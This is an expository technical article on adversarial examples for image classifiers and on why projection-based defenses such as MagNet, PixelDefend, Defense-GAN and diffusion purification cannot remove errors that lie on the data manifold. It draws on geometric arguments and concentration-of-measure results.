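# On-Manifold Adversarial Examples and the Limits of Projection-Based Defenses

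## What is a projection defense, and what is it meant to remove?

A projection defense is a way to protect an image classifier from inputs designed to mislead it. Before the classifier labels an image, the defense replaces the image with the closest match that a generative model can produce. A generative model is a neural network that has learned from examples to make realistic images. The replacement should show the same thing as the original picture, without whatever the attacker added. Researchers proposed the first projection defenses in 2017 and 2018, and others broke or badly weakened them within about a year. Versions that use newer generative models are still appearing.

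### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input designed to make a classifier give the wrong label, even though the correct one is clear to a human. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues introduced the term in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give it a chosen wrong label, and the changes they found were nearly invisible. In one set of pictures, AlexNet, then a leading image classifier, labelled every altered image an ostrich.

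A year later Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, showed that a single step of calculation is often enough. The attacker works out, for every pixel value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the classifier's error, and then moves every value by the same small amount ε in the harmful direction:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y its true label, θ the classifier's parameters and J the loss, which training minimizes. In the standard illustration, reprinted in the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019), the classifier labels a photograph of a panda as a gibbon after the change. Goodfellow and his co-authors used an ε of 0.007, which corresponds to the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary 8-bit image file can record.

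Random noise lowers a network's accuracy far less than a crafted change of the same size. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues added so much random noise that the digits were hardly readable, and a network still got 51% of them right. Crafted changes about a sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero.

The perturbation budget is the largest change the attacker may make to an input, measured by a stated norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change. On CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, a common budget is 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, which lets each colour value move by up to eight steps out of 255. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the classifier's design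 and weights and the defense, but not the random numbers that a randomised defense will draw. Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that the system still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget, so a high figure may mean only that nobody has yet tried a good enough attack.

### The manifold hypothesis and the assumption built on it

A CIFAR-10 image is a list of 3,072 numbers, and a list picked at random almost always looks like static. According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a set of much lower dimension than the space of all possible pixel values. This set, called the data manifold, is like a thin curved sheet in a large room.

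One simple dataset contains 698 pictures of one sculpted face, each with 4,096 pixel values. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional surface. Yet in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), eight methods gave estimates from about 3.5 to about 26. For natural photographs, nobody knows the underlying variables. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (2021) put the dimension of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, between 26 and 43, compared with 150,528 pixel values per image. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) found that common image datasets also seem to fall into disconnected pieces, roughly one per class, with different dimensions. There is therefore decent evidence that the manifold has far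 fewer dimensions than the pixel space, but a projection defense also needs to know where the manifold lies.

The defense also assumes that normal data lie on a low-dimensional manifold and adversarial examples lie off it. Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) call this the "on-manifold conjecture" in *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*. It is plausible because a classifier is trained only on real images, and Goodfellow and colleagues had already suggested that networks do well on naturally occurring data and fail at points that have low probability under the data distribution. An attacked image can be written as x + δ, where x is a real image and δ is the attacker's change. If the conjecture holds and δ points away from the manifold, the defense can replace x + δ with the nearest point on the manifold. That point is close to x, so the classifier will probably label it as it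 would have labelled x.

Meng and Chen (2017) went further in *MagNet* and put the assumption into their definition of an adversarial example, which must be an input that does not occur naturally. They count a natural image that the classifier gets wrong as an ordinary test error, and add that finding such images by brute force would take a great deal of human labelling. The definition is convenient, but it does not make a classifier secure, because an attacker who has a better method than brute force for finding errors among realistic images will still use that method.

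### Invert and classify

A generator is a network G that turns a short vector z, the latent code, into an image G(z). Because z has far fewer entries than the image has pixel values, the images G can produce form a low-dimensional set. This set, called the learned manifold, stands in for the data manifold, which has no known explicit description.

Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, set out the usual procedure under the name Invert and Classify. They meant it as a target for their own attack and did not recommend it. Given an input x, a generator G and a classifier C, it runs as follows:

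1. Search for the latent code z* that makes the distance ‖G(z) − x‖ as small as possible. The search uses gradient descent: it starts from some z and repeatedly adjusts it in the direction that shortens the distance.
2. If the remaining distance ‖G(z*) − x‖ is at or above a threshold η, reject x as unnatural. (Some versions leave this step out.)
3. Otherwise give G(z*) to the classifier and report its label, C(G(z*)).

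The classifier never receives x. This defense has at least two practical weaknesses. Gradient descent can stop at a code that is better than nearby codes but not the best overall, so the "projection" only approximates the nearest point. Also, η must be large enough to allow for the reconstruction error, the distance between a real image and the closest image the generator can produce, or the defense will reject ordinary photographs.

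### Four versions of the idea

MagNet, from 2017, uses autoencoders, networks that encode an image in a simpler internal form and then rebuild it. Meng and Chen trained theirs only on normal images, expecting them to rebuild normal images well and others badly. Detectors reject an input if rebuilding it changes the image or its label probabilities too much. A "reformer" rebuilds the remaining inputs in one pass, with no search, and sends the results to the classifier. Against attackers who did not know the defense, MagNet kept accuracy above 99% on MNIST for nine of ten attacks. Meng and Chen reported that the reformer failed every time against a white-box attacker, so they trained several autoencoders and picked one at random to keep the attacker from knowing which was in use. Within months, Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated this defense in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial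 Attacks" are Not Robust*. They trained 32 autoencoders of their own, built images that fooled all of them, and found that the same images fooled MagNet in 99% of cases on MNIST and 100% on CIFAR-10. The average ℓ2 change they needed on CIFAR-10 rose only from 0.30 without the defense to 0.45 with it.

Song, Nowozin and colleagues (2017) gave direct evidence for the off-manifold assumption in *PixelDefend*. They trained a PixelCNN on clean CIFAR-10 images. A PixelCNN is a generative model that assigns a probability to an image by predicting each pixel value from the ones before it. They then measured the likelihood of test images after changing pixel values by up to eight steps out of 255, using five methods that included plain random noise. The perturbed images were systematically less likely than clean ones, typically by several orders of magnitude, although the model had no information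 about the attacks or the classifier.

The attacks did lower the images' likelihood, but low likelihood cannot be what makes an image adversarial. Random noise lowered it too, and the undefended classifier still labelled 87% of the noisy images correctly, compared with none under the strongest attack. Nothing in the attacks kept the images realistic, so the experiment shows only that such unconstrained attacks usually produce unlikely images. It doesn't show whether an attacker who tried to stay in the likely region would find errors there.

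PixelDefend looks for the most probable image within a fixed distance of the input, which differs slightly from finding the nearest point on a learned manifold. An exact search is infeasible, so it goes through the image one value at a time, replacing each with the most probable value within 16 steps of the original. With an ordinary classifier, Song and colleagues reported 46% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an attack budget of eight steps, compared with zero for the same classifier without the defense. They also tried attacking the whole system, including the defense. Computing gradients through the long chain of pixel predictions took about ten hours for 100 images, and the attack fooled the system on none of them. They took this as a sign that such attacks would be hard to find.

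In 2018 Athalye and colleagues attacked PixelDefend by running the purifier as normal to get its output, but treating it as a step that returns its input unchanged when computing the gradient. The resulting gradient is only approximate, but a purified image is close to the original, so the error is small enough for many steps to add up to a successful attack. Robust accuracy fell from the reported 46% to 9%. Combining PixelDefend with a classifier trained on adversarial examples was no more robust than using that classifier alone.

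*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) follows the invert-and-classify procedure most literally, applying it to handwritten digits and small pictures of clothing. Its generator comes from a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network learns to make images while a second learns to tell them from real ones. For each input, the defense starts from several random latent codes, takes a fixed number of gradient steps from each, and classifies the best reconstruction. Its designers expected legitimate images to lie close to the generator's range and adversarial ones to lie further away. Later attacks overcame this defense too, by searching the generator's own outputs for adversarial examples.

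DiffPure, the work of Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, replaces the search with noise. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time. DiffPure first mixes random noise into the attacked image xₐ,

x(t*) = √α(t*) · xₐ + √(1 − α(t*)) · ε,

where ε is now Gaussian noise and α(t*) shrinks from 1 towards 0 as the chosen time t* grows. It then runs the denoising process from t* back to zero and classifies the result. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images draw closer together as the noise increases. Too much noise, however, also wipes out what the picture shows, so t* has to be small; they used 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 for CIFAR-10. This is projection in a loose sense only, since nothing in the method looks for a nearest point and two runs on the same input give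 different outputs. Nor does purification usually bring back the original. Response maps in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) suggest that purifiers mostly weaken a perturbation by smoothing it.

### Two separate questions

PixelDefend failed against an attack that computed gradients better. Athalye and colleagues call the underlying fault "obfuscated gradients". A defense with this fault looks robust because the attacker's search gets no useful direction, but the adversarial examples still exist. They examined nine defenses from one 2018 conference and found this fault in seven.

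Robustness estimates for diffusion purification have similarly been revised down. The shortcut that worked on PixelDefend works poorly on diffusion models because these models substantially change even clean images, as *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* explains. Nie et al. therefore computed gradients with the memory-saving adjoint method and reported 70.64% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. *NADD* (2026) notes that this method can overstate robustness. *ADBM* (2024) computed the full gradient through every denoising step, averaged over the randomness, and measured 45.83%. So far, attackers have mostly been able to get usable gradients through projections, but this has to be tested for each defense.

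Even a perfect projection may not protect the classifier. Suppose the search always finds the nearest point, the learned manifold matches the data manifold exactly, and the attacker gets no gradient. The projection still leaves any image already on the manifold unchanged, so the classifier is safe only if it makes no errors there that an attacker could reach.

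## Why can a perfect projection not remove an adversarial example on the manifold?

Write M for the manifold, f for the classifier and p for the projection, so that p(x) is the point of M nearest to x and the defended system reports f(p(x)). The argument that errors on M survive a perfect projection then takes three steps:

1. Let x′ be a point on M. No other point is at distance zero from x′, so p(x′) = x′.
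2. It follows that f(p(x′)) = f(x′). At x′ the defended system and the bare classifier give the same label.
3. If f mislabels x′, the defended system mislabels it too.

The argument holds for any dimension of M, any norm, and any method the attacker used to find x′. Rejecting inputs that lie too far from the manifold does not help either, because x′ is at distance zero and passes any threshold. Athalye and colleagues noted that a perfect projector would not modify an adversarial example that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. Zhou, Liang and Chen observe in *Manifold Projection for Adversarial Defense on Face Recognition* that a search for the best latent code will rebuild such an image, which makes the defense "meaningless".

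The same property lets the attacker avoid computing gradients through the projection, which is difficult. Athalye and colleagues suggest searching only among points h(z) that the projection p leaves unchanged. For these points, f(p(h(z))) equals f(h(z)), so the attacker can differentiate f and h and ignore p.

### How far away is the nearest failure?

An attacker usually has to stay within a perturbation budget, so it matters how close the errors on M are to a clean image. Let x be a clean image on M with true label y, and let e be the budget. Suppose every point of M within 2e of x also has true label y.

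If f mislabels some point of M within e of x, the attacker submits that point, the projection returns it, and the defense fails.

Now suppose the attacker has found any successful input x′ within e of x, on M or off it. Let q = p(x′) be the point where the projection puts it. Since x is itself on M, the nearest point q cannot be further from x′ than x is:

‖q − x′‖ ≤ ‖x − x′‖ ≤ e

By the triangle inequality,

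‖q − x‖ ≤ ‖q − x′‖ + ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ 2e

The attack succeeded, so f(q) ≠ y. That makes q an error on M within 2e of x.

So if the nearest error of f on M is at distance r from x, the smallest successful attack on the defended system has a size between r/2 and r. The behavior of f away from M no longer matters, so the defense is about as good as the accuracy of f on M near x.

The factor of two is sometimes nearly reached. Let M be a circle of radius 1 and x the point (1, 0). If an attacker moves x a distance of 1.01, just past the centre to (−0.01, 0), the nearest point of the circle is (−1, 0), at distance 2 from x. This cannot happen on a flat M, because perpendicular projection never moves two points further apart, so the smallest successful attack has size exactly r.

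*Geometry-Preserving Neural Architectures on Manifolds with Boundary* (2026) uses the same inequality for networks whose outputs should lie on a known manifold, and proves that projecting an approximate output at most doubles its error. The theorem applies only within the manifold's "reach", the distance up to which every point has a single nearest point on M. The bound above doesn't need that condition, because it holds for whichever nearest point p returns. But beyond the reach, a tiny change to x′ can move the projection to a distant part of M.

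*A Manifold View of Adversarial Risk* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for whole data distributions. Adversarial risk at budget e is the chance that a randomly drawn data point has an error within e of it. If a classifier has no errors in the directions perpendicular to M, its adversarial risk at e is at most its ordinary error rate plus its on-manifold risk at 2e, provided e is small enough for the shape of M. Projection brings a classifier close to this condition, because if a point x on M is moved a short distance perpendicular to M, projection sends it back to x.

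They also built a classifier f to show how much projection can reduce adversarial risk. M is a segment of length 1 in the plane, and f labels every point on it correctly. Above and below the segment, f's decision boundary is far from M except at many very narrow dips, where it comes within e/2 of M. Moving straight up leads to an error from only a tiny share of points on M, and moving along M never does. But a diagonal step of length e can reach a dip from every point, so the adversarial risk is 1. Projecting onto M would reduce that risk to zero, since f makes no errors there.

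### A worked example in two dimensions

Let M be the horizontal axis of the plane. The true label is positive when x₁ is above −0.5, and the classifier is

f(x) = sign(x₁ + 3x₂)

On M, where x₂ = 0, f reduces to the sign of x₁, so it puts the class boundary at 0 instead of −0.5. It also gives x₂ three times the weight of x₁, although x₂ carries no information about the label. Training would not have penalised this weight, because clean data always have x₂ = 0.

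The classifier f correctly labels the clean point (0.4, 0) positive. The point's distance to the line x₁ + 3x₂ = 0 is 0.4/√10, or about 0.126. The shortest attack moves it to (0.36, −0.12), and just past there f labels it negative. Most of that movement is perpendicular to M. The projection removes the vertical −0.12 and keeps the horizontal −0.04, which leaves (0.36, 0), a point f labels correctly.

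The defended classifier is f(p(x)) = sign(x₁). An attacker starting from the same point has to move 0.4 to the left to fool it, more than three times as far as without the projection. If f gave x₂ a weight of 100, the undefended distance would be about 0.004 and the defended distance would still be 0.4.

But the defended classifier fails at a distance of 0.4, although the true class boundary is 0.9 away. Every point of M with x₁ between −0.5 and 0 is positive, but f labels it negative, and the projection does not move it. A clean input at (−0.2, 0) therefore gets the wrong label even without an attack.

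Chen, Li and Zhang (2022), in *Self-Healing Robust Neural Networks via Closed-Loop Control*, give a similar example in which the classifier has no errors on the line. Projection raises its accuracy on attacked points from 0% to 100%. They also prove, for a simplified linear network, that full projection removes the part of a perturbation perpendicular to the manifold and leaves the parallel part.

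Another of their results suggests why the gain can be large. It assumes a linear classifier with a randomly oriented boundary, and data in a flat r-dimensional subspace of a d-dimensional space. The distance to an error in the full space is then, on average, at most √(r/d) times the distance along the subspace. With the ImageNet figures given earlier, this ratio is under 2%. Real images do not lie in a flat subspace and real classifiers are not linear, so the figure is only an illustration.

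### A classifier with no errors on the manifold

Suppose f were correct on all of M. An attack within e can move the projected point q at most 2e from the clean image, and f labels q correctly. The defended system can misclassify the image only if q belongs to another class. So every clean image more than 2e from the nearest image of another class is safe from such attacks.

In the example, this means moving f's boundary so that it crosses the manifold at the true class boundary, with f(x) = sign(x₁ + 0.5 + 3x₂). Starting from (0.4, 0), the undefended classifier now fails at a perturbation size of about 0.285. The defended one fails only at 0.9, where the projected point crosses the true class boundary.

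Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, give this reasoning as the rationale for Invert and Classify. They model each class as its own piece of the manifold, with gaps between the pieces. If f separates the pieces, every point it gets wrong must lie off M, and projection can be expected to correct it. If the smallest gap is also wider than 2e, every clean image is safe. The argument is weak because it requires f to separate the pieces, which means classifying every realistic image correctly, including those in no test set. A classifier that gets even a few clean test images wrong does not meet this condition.

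### Why the true label must stay the same

Moving along M can change an input's true label. If an attacker reshapes a handwritten 5 until it is a 6 and the classifier labels it "6", the classifier is right. In the worked example, moving from (0.4, 0) to (−0.6, 0) changes f's output from positive to negative, but the true label changes as well.

Whether that move counts as an attack depends on the definition. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, found three in use, which compare the classifier's answer at the altered input x′ with different things:

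| Definition | Compares f(x′) with | (0.4, 0) moved to (−0.6, 0) | (−0.2, 0) moved to (−0.21, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | the classifier's answer at x | counts | does not count |
| Corrupted instance | the true label of x | counts | counts |
| Error region | the true label of x′ | does not count | counts |

The definitions agree if the classifier was right about x and small changes never alter the true label. Both assumptions are reasonable for faint noise on a correctly classified photograph. They are much less safe for changes along the manifold, so the fixed-point argument needs the error-region definition, which Diochnos and colleagues also recommend for general use. But as *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) points out, one usually can't measure it, because nobody has labels for the altered inputs.

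Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, count an altered input as adversarial only if the classifier f gets it wrong and the original label is still the most probable one under the true data distribution. In their example, one class is always at 0 and the other always at ε. A point moved from 0 to ε becomes a genuine member of the other class, so it is not adversarial, even though it looks as if no classifier could withstand a change of size ε. The definition makes sense only where the data distribution gives the input some probability, so it can be exact on the manifold, but off the manifold the "true label" depends on human judgement.

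Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, so that anything the "5" generator produced counted as a 5. When they used one generator for all classes, some altered characters crossed into another class, even though they had cut the allowed change to the latent code from 0.3 to 0.1. With synthetic data, researchers can guarantee that the class stays the same. The attack in *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) does this by keeping every point on the sphere it started from, since the sphere defines the class.

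### Two manifolds, four cases

So far M has stood for a single set, but a real defense projects onto a learned manifold that differs from the data manifold. An adversarial example can therefore lie on both manifolds, on only one, or on neither.

If an adversarial example lies on the data manifold and the generator can produce it, the projection returns it unchanged and the classifier still gets it wrong. A better generator wouldn't help, because even a perfect one would have to be able to produce this realistic image, so the only remedy is a better classifier.

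Projection also leaves an example unchanged if it lies on the learned manifold but not the real one, and f still misclassifies it. The error here comes from the generator, which produces something the real data do not contain. Jang and colleagues prove that some mismatched generators must do this. Such an output may be a blur between two classes with no clear label, in which case it is not an adversarial example. Jalal and colleagues stress that a generated image is not guaranteed to be close to a real one, so an attacker limited to small perturbations has to enforce that closeness separately.

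When the example lies on the data manifold but the generator cannot produce it, the fixed-point argument no longer applies. The projection has to move the image, which can help or hurt classification. In the worked example, suppose the generator has learned the line x₂ = 0.2 when the data lie on x₂ = 0. The projection moves the misclassified point (−0.2, 0) up to (−0.2, 0.2), where f happens to be right. If the generator had learned x₂ = −0.2, the projection would move the correctly classified point (0.4, 0) down to (0.4, −0.2), where f is wrong. A generator that cannot reproduce attacked images of some kind will usually fail on clean images of that kind too. Zhou and colleagues ran Defense-GAN on photographs of faces and found that the reconstructions no longer showed the same person.

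The defense was built for examples on neither manifold, typically real photographs with faint noise added. It works if f correctly classifies the generated image that the projection returns. The 2e bound still holds approximately, after allowing for the generator's reconstruction error.

### What the argument assumes

The fixed-point argument needs four premises:

1. The defense leaves points on its own manifold where they are. Real defenses only approximate this. Defense-GAN's search often shifts an image that its generator could have produced exactly, and diffusion purifiers alter even clean images.
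2. The adversarial example lies on the set that the defense projects onto. Zhou and colleagues try to avoid this by aiming for only the most probable part of the manifold. Their system generates 1,000 variants from a shrunken copy of the input and keeps the nearest. This relies on their assumption that attacks along the manifold end up in its less probable parts.
3. The classifier is wrong about the example, whose true label is clear.
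4. The attacker is allowed to use it, either because it is within budget of a clean image or because there is no budget.

The last two depend on how many realistic images a trained classifier gets wrong and how close those images are to the ones it gets right, so geometry cannot establish them.

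## Must a nearly perfect classifier still have errors close by on the manifold?

With natural images, nobody can confirm that an error lies exactly on the data manifold, because nobody knows the manifold's exact shape. Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) avoided this problem in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (also cited as *Adversarial Spheres*) by building a dataset whose manifold has a simple formula. In the main experiment, a network with no measurable test error still had errors close to typical points, and a theorem in the paper explains why even a small error rate can put errors that close. The theorem depends heavily on dimension, though, and images seem to have too few dimensions for us to learn much about them from it.

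### Two concentric spheres

The data lie on two spheres centred at the origin in 500-dimensional space. The inner sphere, with radius 1, is one class, and the outer sphere, with radius 1.3, is the other. A perfect classifier would only have to check whether a point's distance from the origin is above or below, say, 1.15.

Gilmer and colleagues trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 50 million random points. It made no mistakes on 10 million new test points from each sphere.

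The attack stays on the sphere it starts on, so the true label cannot change. It takes a small step in the direction that most increases the classifier's loss, rescales the point to its original length, and repeats this up to 1,000 times, stopping at the first error. From random starting points on the inner sphere, the attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18. Two random points on that sphere are usually about 1.41 apart, and the closest pair among 10,000 random points was 1.25 apart.

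These errors cannot come from an imperfect generator, because no generator is involved. A perfect projection is also easy to compute here, by rescaling the input to length 1 or 1.3, whichever is nearer. This projection would not move any of the misclassified points.

A simpler network shows how errors can be so rare and yet so close. It assigns a point to the outer sphere when

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1,

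where z is the input after a rotation and the α's are learned coefficients. This classifier is perfect exactly when every coefficient lies between 1/1.3² (about 0.59) and 1. After training on a million points, it also made no errors on 20 million test points, but most of its coefficients were outside the range (the paper gives the number as 325 in one place and 394 in another). A random point has a little of its length in every direction, so coefficients that are too large and too small cancel out. An attacker can instead shift the point's length towards the directions with bad coefficients.

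With 50 million training points, the same network got all 500 coefficients right and had no adversarial examples. Errors on the spheres are therefore avoidable. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) reaches a similar result by linking any two points closer than a threshold slightly above 1.41. Because the dimension is high, nearly all points on the inner sphere link to one another, while points on the outer sphere are usually about 1.84 apart and stay isolated. This gives a classifier that is nearly perfect even under attack.

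### Why a small error rate can put errors near almost every point

Let μ be the share of the inner sphere that a classifier gets wrong, and d the average distance from a random point on the sphere to the nearest error. Gilmer and colleagues proved that d is at most on the order of Φ⁻¹(1 − μ)/√n, where n is the dimension, and they use this expression to approximate the largest possible d. The term Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share μ of a normal distribution lies. For an error rate of 1 in 1,000, it is 3.09.

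The reason is concentration of measure. In many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small. On a unit sphere in n dimensions, the squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is only about 1/√n, or 0.045 in 500 dimensions. Whichever direction we call north, almost all of the sphere's area therefore lies in a thin band around the equator. A cap around the north pole that holds a thousandth of the area has to reach down to a height of about 3.09/√500, or 0.14, so it is about 0.14 away from a typical point.

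A classifier's errors need not form a cap, but a cap is the best case because it is as far from the rest of the sphere, on average, as a set of its size can be. This follows from a classical result called an isoperimetric inequality. Scattering the errors brings them closer to typical points.

Gilmer and colleagues tested 60 trained networks of three designs, the largest with eight layers and 29 million parameters. Whenever they could measure the error rate, the average distance to the nearest error was close to the theorem's upper limit for that rate. Lowering the error rate increases this distance only slowly. In 500 dimensions, doubling the distance from 0.14 to 0.28 would require cutting the error rate from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 3 billion.

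Later papers extended the argument beyond spheres. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) covers bell-shaped distributions, among others, and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) covers images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided each class takes up enough space.

### Images have far fewer dimensions

The formula gives very different distances as the dimension falls:

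| Error rate | 500 dimensions | 152 dimensions | 40 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.49 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.21 | 0.39 | 0.75 |

At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the theorem's limit is 0.14 in 500 dimensions but 0.49 in 40. The two spheres are only 0.3 apart, so in 40 dimensions the theorem allows the nearest error on a point's own sphere to be further away than the other class. Consistent with this, the attack found no errors in any dimension below 100 that Gilmer and colleagues tried, although it could have missed some.

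The manifold's dimension matters here, not the dimension of the surrounding space. Placing the same spheres in a 150,000-dimensional space would not bring errors on them any closer together. *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* estimated 26 to 43 dimensions for ImageNet. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) estimated about 20 to 45 for single classes of natural images.

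These numbers may be too low. Salvatore and colleagues call their estimates lower bounds, because the method underestimates the dimension unless the number of examples is enormous. The eight methods in *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* gave estimates from about 8 to 85 for the handwritten digit 1. *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Radio Galaxy Zoo using Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that a newer method gave 66 for the digit 1 and 152 for the digit 9. But even with 152 dimensions, the distance would be nearly twice that found for 500, and none of these estimates for real images is in the thousands.

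Images also do not spread evenly over a sphere. MNIST digits vary far more in some directions than in others, and Gilmer and colleagues used this to show that no theorem as strong as the one for spheres can hold for MNIST. They took the direction of greatest variation and treated the 1% of images furthest along it as hypothetical errors. The average distance from an image to this region was 6.59. An ordinary network with an error rate of 0.7% had errors at an average distance of 1.3, about five times closer. No known classifier has this hypothetical error region, but the example shows that the geometry of the data does not force errors to be as close as they are.

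### A limit for data from a smooth generator

Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, derived a limit for data that come from a generator. They assume that every image is g(z), where g is smooth and the latent code z has d independent entries drawn from a standard bell curve. In the simplest version, smoothness means that moving z by a distance t moves the image by at most L·t, for some fixed number L.

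They define the in-distribution robustness of an image x = g(z) as the distance to the nearest generated image that the classifier f labels differently:

r_in(x) = min over r of ‖g(z + r) − x‖, subject to f(g(z + r)) ≠ f(x)

If f gives no single label to more than half of the images, the share of images with r_in(x) ≤ η is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−η²/(2L²)).

Setting η = 2L gives 83%. The proof again uses an isoperimetric inequality, this time for bell-shaped data. Whether 2L is a small change depends on d. A typical latent code has a length of about √d. If images have the same typical length and L is 1, a change of 2L is 20% of an image's length when d is 100 and 2% when d is 10,000.

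The theorem holds for every classifier, including a perfect one, because r_in uses the prediction-change definition. The theorem therefore limits how far images can be from a change in predicted label, but it does not show that a classifier makes errors on the manifold.

Fawzi and colleagues also estimated the limit for two datasets, using generators with d = 100. The table gives robustness as a fraction of the typical length of an image, at the level that a quarter of images fall below:

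| | House numbers (SVHN) | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Limit for any classifier | 0.36 | 0.10 |
| Trained classifiers, generated images only | 0.031 to 0.033 | 0.0048 to 0.0083 |
| Trained classifiers, any perturbation | 0.0039 to 0.014 | 0.0002 to 0.0020 |

Even among generated images, the trained classifiers' predictions changed at distances at most a tenth of the limit, so the theorem accounts for little of their fragility. Fawzi and colleagues suspect that their limit for images is too high because they had to make cautious assumptions about the smoothness of g.

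Fawzi and colleagues also prove that, with projection, a classifier's robustness to arbitrary perturbations is at least half its in-distribution robustness. This is the same factor of two derived earlier for projection defenses. They present projection as a practical way to make a classifier more robust.

### How many close errors do image data force?

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) replied directly to Fawzi and colleagues in *Understanding the Intrinsic Robustness of Image Distributions using Conditional Generative Models*. They trained an ordinary generator on MNIST and estimated L at 27. With that value, the earlier theorem gave no limit for ℓ2 perturbations smaller than 3.0. L is large because a single generator has to cover the differences between classes as well as the variation within each one. They therefore used a generator that takes the class as an input and acts as a separate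 generator for each class. For the digits 0 to 4, this lowered L to between about 8 and 10.

Their version counts only real errors, with the class given to the generator as the true label. If a classifier gets a share α of each class wrong, the share of images that have an error on the manifold within a distance ε is at least about

Φ(Φ⁻¹(α) + ε/L),

where Φ(t) is the share of a bell curve that lies below t standard deviations above the average.

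For a 5% error rate and ε equal to L, the theorem requires errors within reach of at least 26% of images, which would be a serious limit. The limit is much weaker with values from real generators. Zhang and colleagues generated images from ten ImageNet classes and considered classifiers with an error rate of 15%. At an ℓ2 budget of 2.0, the theorem requires errors within reach of only about 18% of images, barely more than the 15% already misclassified. Under attack, the best classifiers they trained failed on just over half of the images. Their method also tends to underestimate L, and a larger L would lower the 18% further.

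Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, had already tested the idea on real datasets without a generator. They searched for a region that contained a set share of the images but had as few other images as possible within the perturbation budget. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, they found a region that contained 14% of the test images and was within reach of 29%. A leading robust classifier of the time had a similar error rate, 13%, but attacks succeeded on 53% of images. On MNIST, the region was within reach of 8% of images and attacks succeeded on 11%, so concentration might explain most of the classifier's failures there. As with the hypothetical errors on MNIST, finding such a region does not mean that any training method can produce a classifier with those errors. But *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) notes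 that a more accurate estimation method later strengthened the conclusion that concentration explains only a small part of adversarial vulnerability.

### When each class fills only a small region

The impossibility theorems assume that each class is fairly spread out. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, studied the opposite case, in which a class is localised, meaning that most of it lies in a region whose volume shrinks exponentially as the dimension grows. They proved that if a robust classifier exists, at least one class must be localised. Localisation alone does not guarantee a robust classifier, since two classes could occupy the same small region. But if the regions are also more than 2ε apart, a robust classifier exists. It gives each class's label to every point within ε of that class's region.

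One example from Pal and colleagues uses a single sphere. Class 1 lies within a distance of 0.1 of a fixed point P, measured along the surface, and class 2 is spread evenly over the rest. Class 1 is concentrated towards P so that its distances from P are spread evenly between 0 and 0.1. A perturbation of 0.01 can therefore push only a tenth of class 1 over the boundary. If class 1 were instead spread evenly over its region, nearly all of it would lie close to the boundary in high dimensions, and a small perturbation could push it into class 2's region.

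This is consistent with the experiment on concentric spheres. Those spheres have no volume and are 0.3 apart, so they meet Pal and colleagues' condition for any perturbation smaller than 0.15. A robust classifier exists and is easy to write down, yet the first network that Gilmer and colleagues trained had errors close to typical points. Localised and well-separated classes make close errors avoidable in principle, but ordinary training may still produce them.

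### Larger images

*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control of Adversarial Examples* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) tested whether image classes are localised and whether larger images are easier to attack. The experiments used photographs of vegetable seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that a classifier had to trace to one of ten generators.

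To test for localisation, the researchers fitted a box around each class and measured the box's volume. The volume shrank at least exponentially as the number of pixels grew. With these volumes, the formula from *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* gives a probability below zero, so it predicts nothing. The estimates are rough because the researchers had to create altered copies of their images to get enough data. They also could not check whether the classes are far enough apart for a robust classifier to exist.

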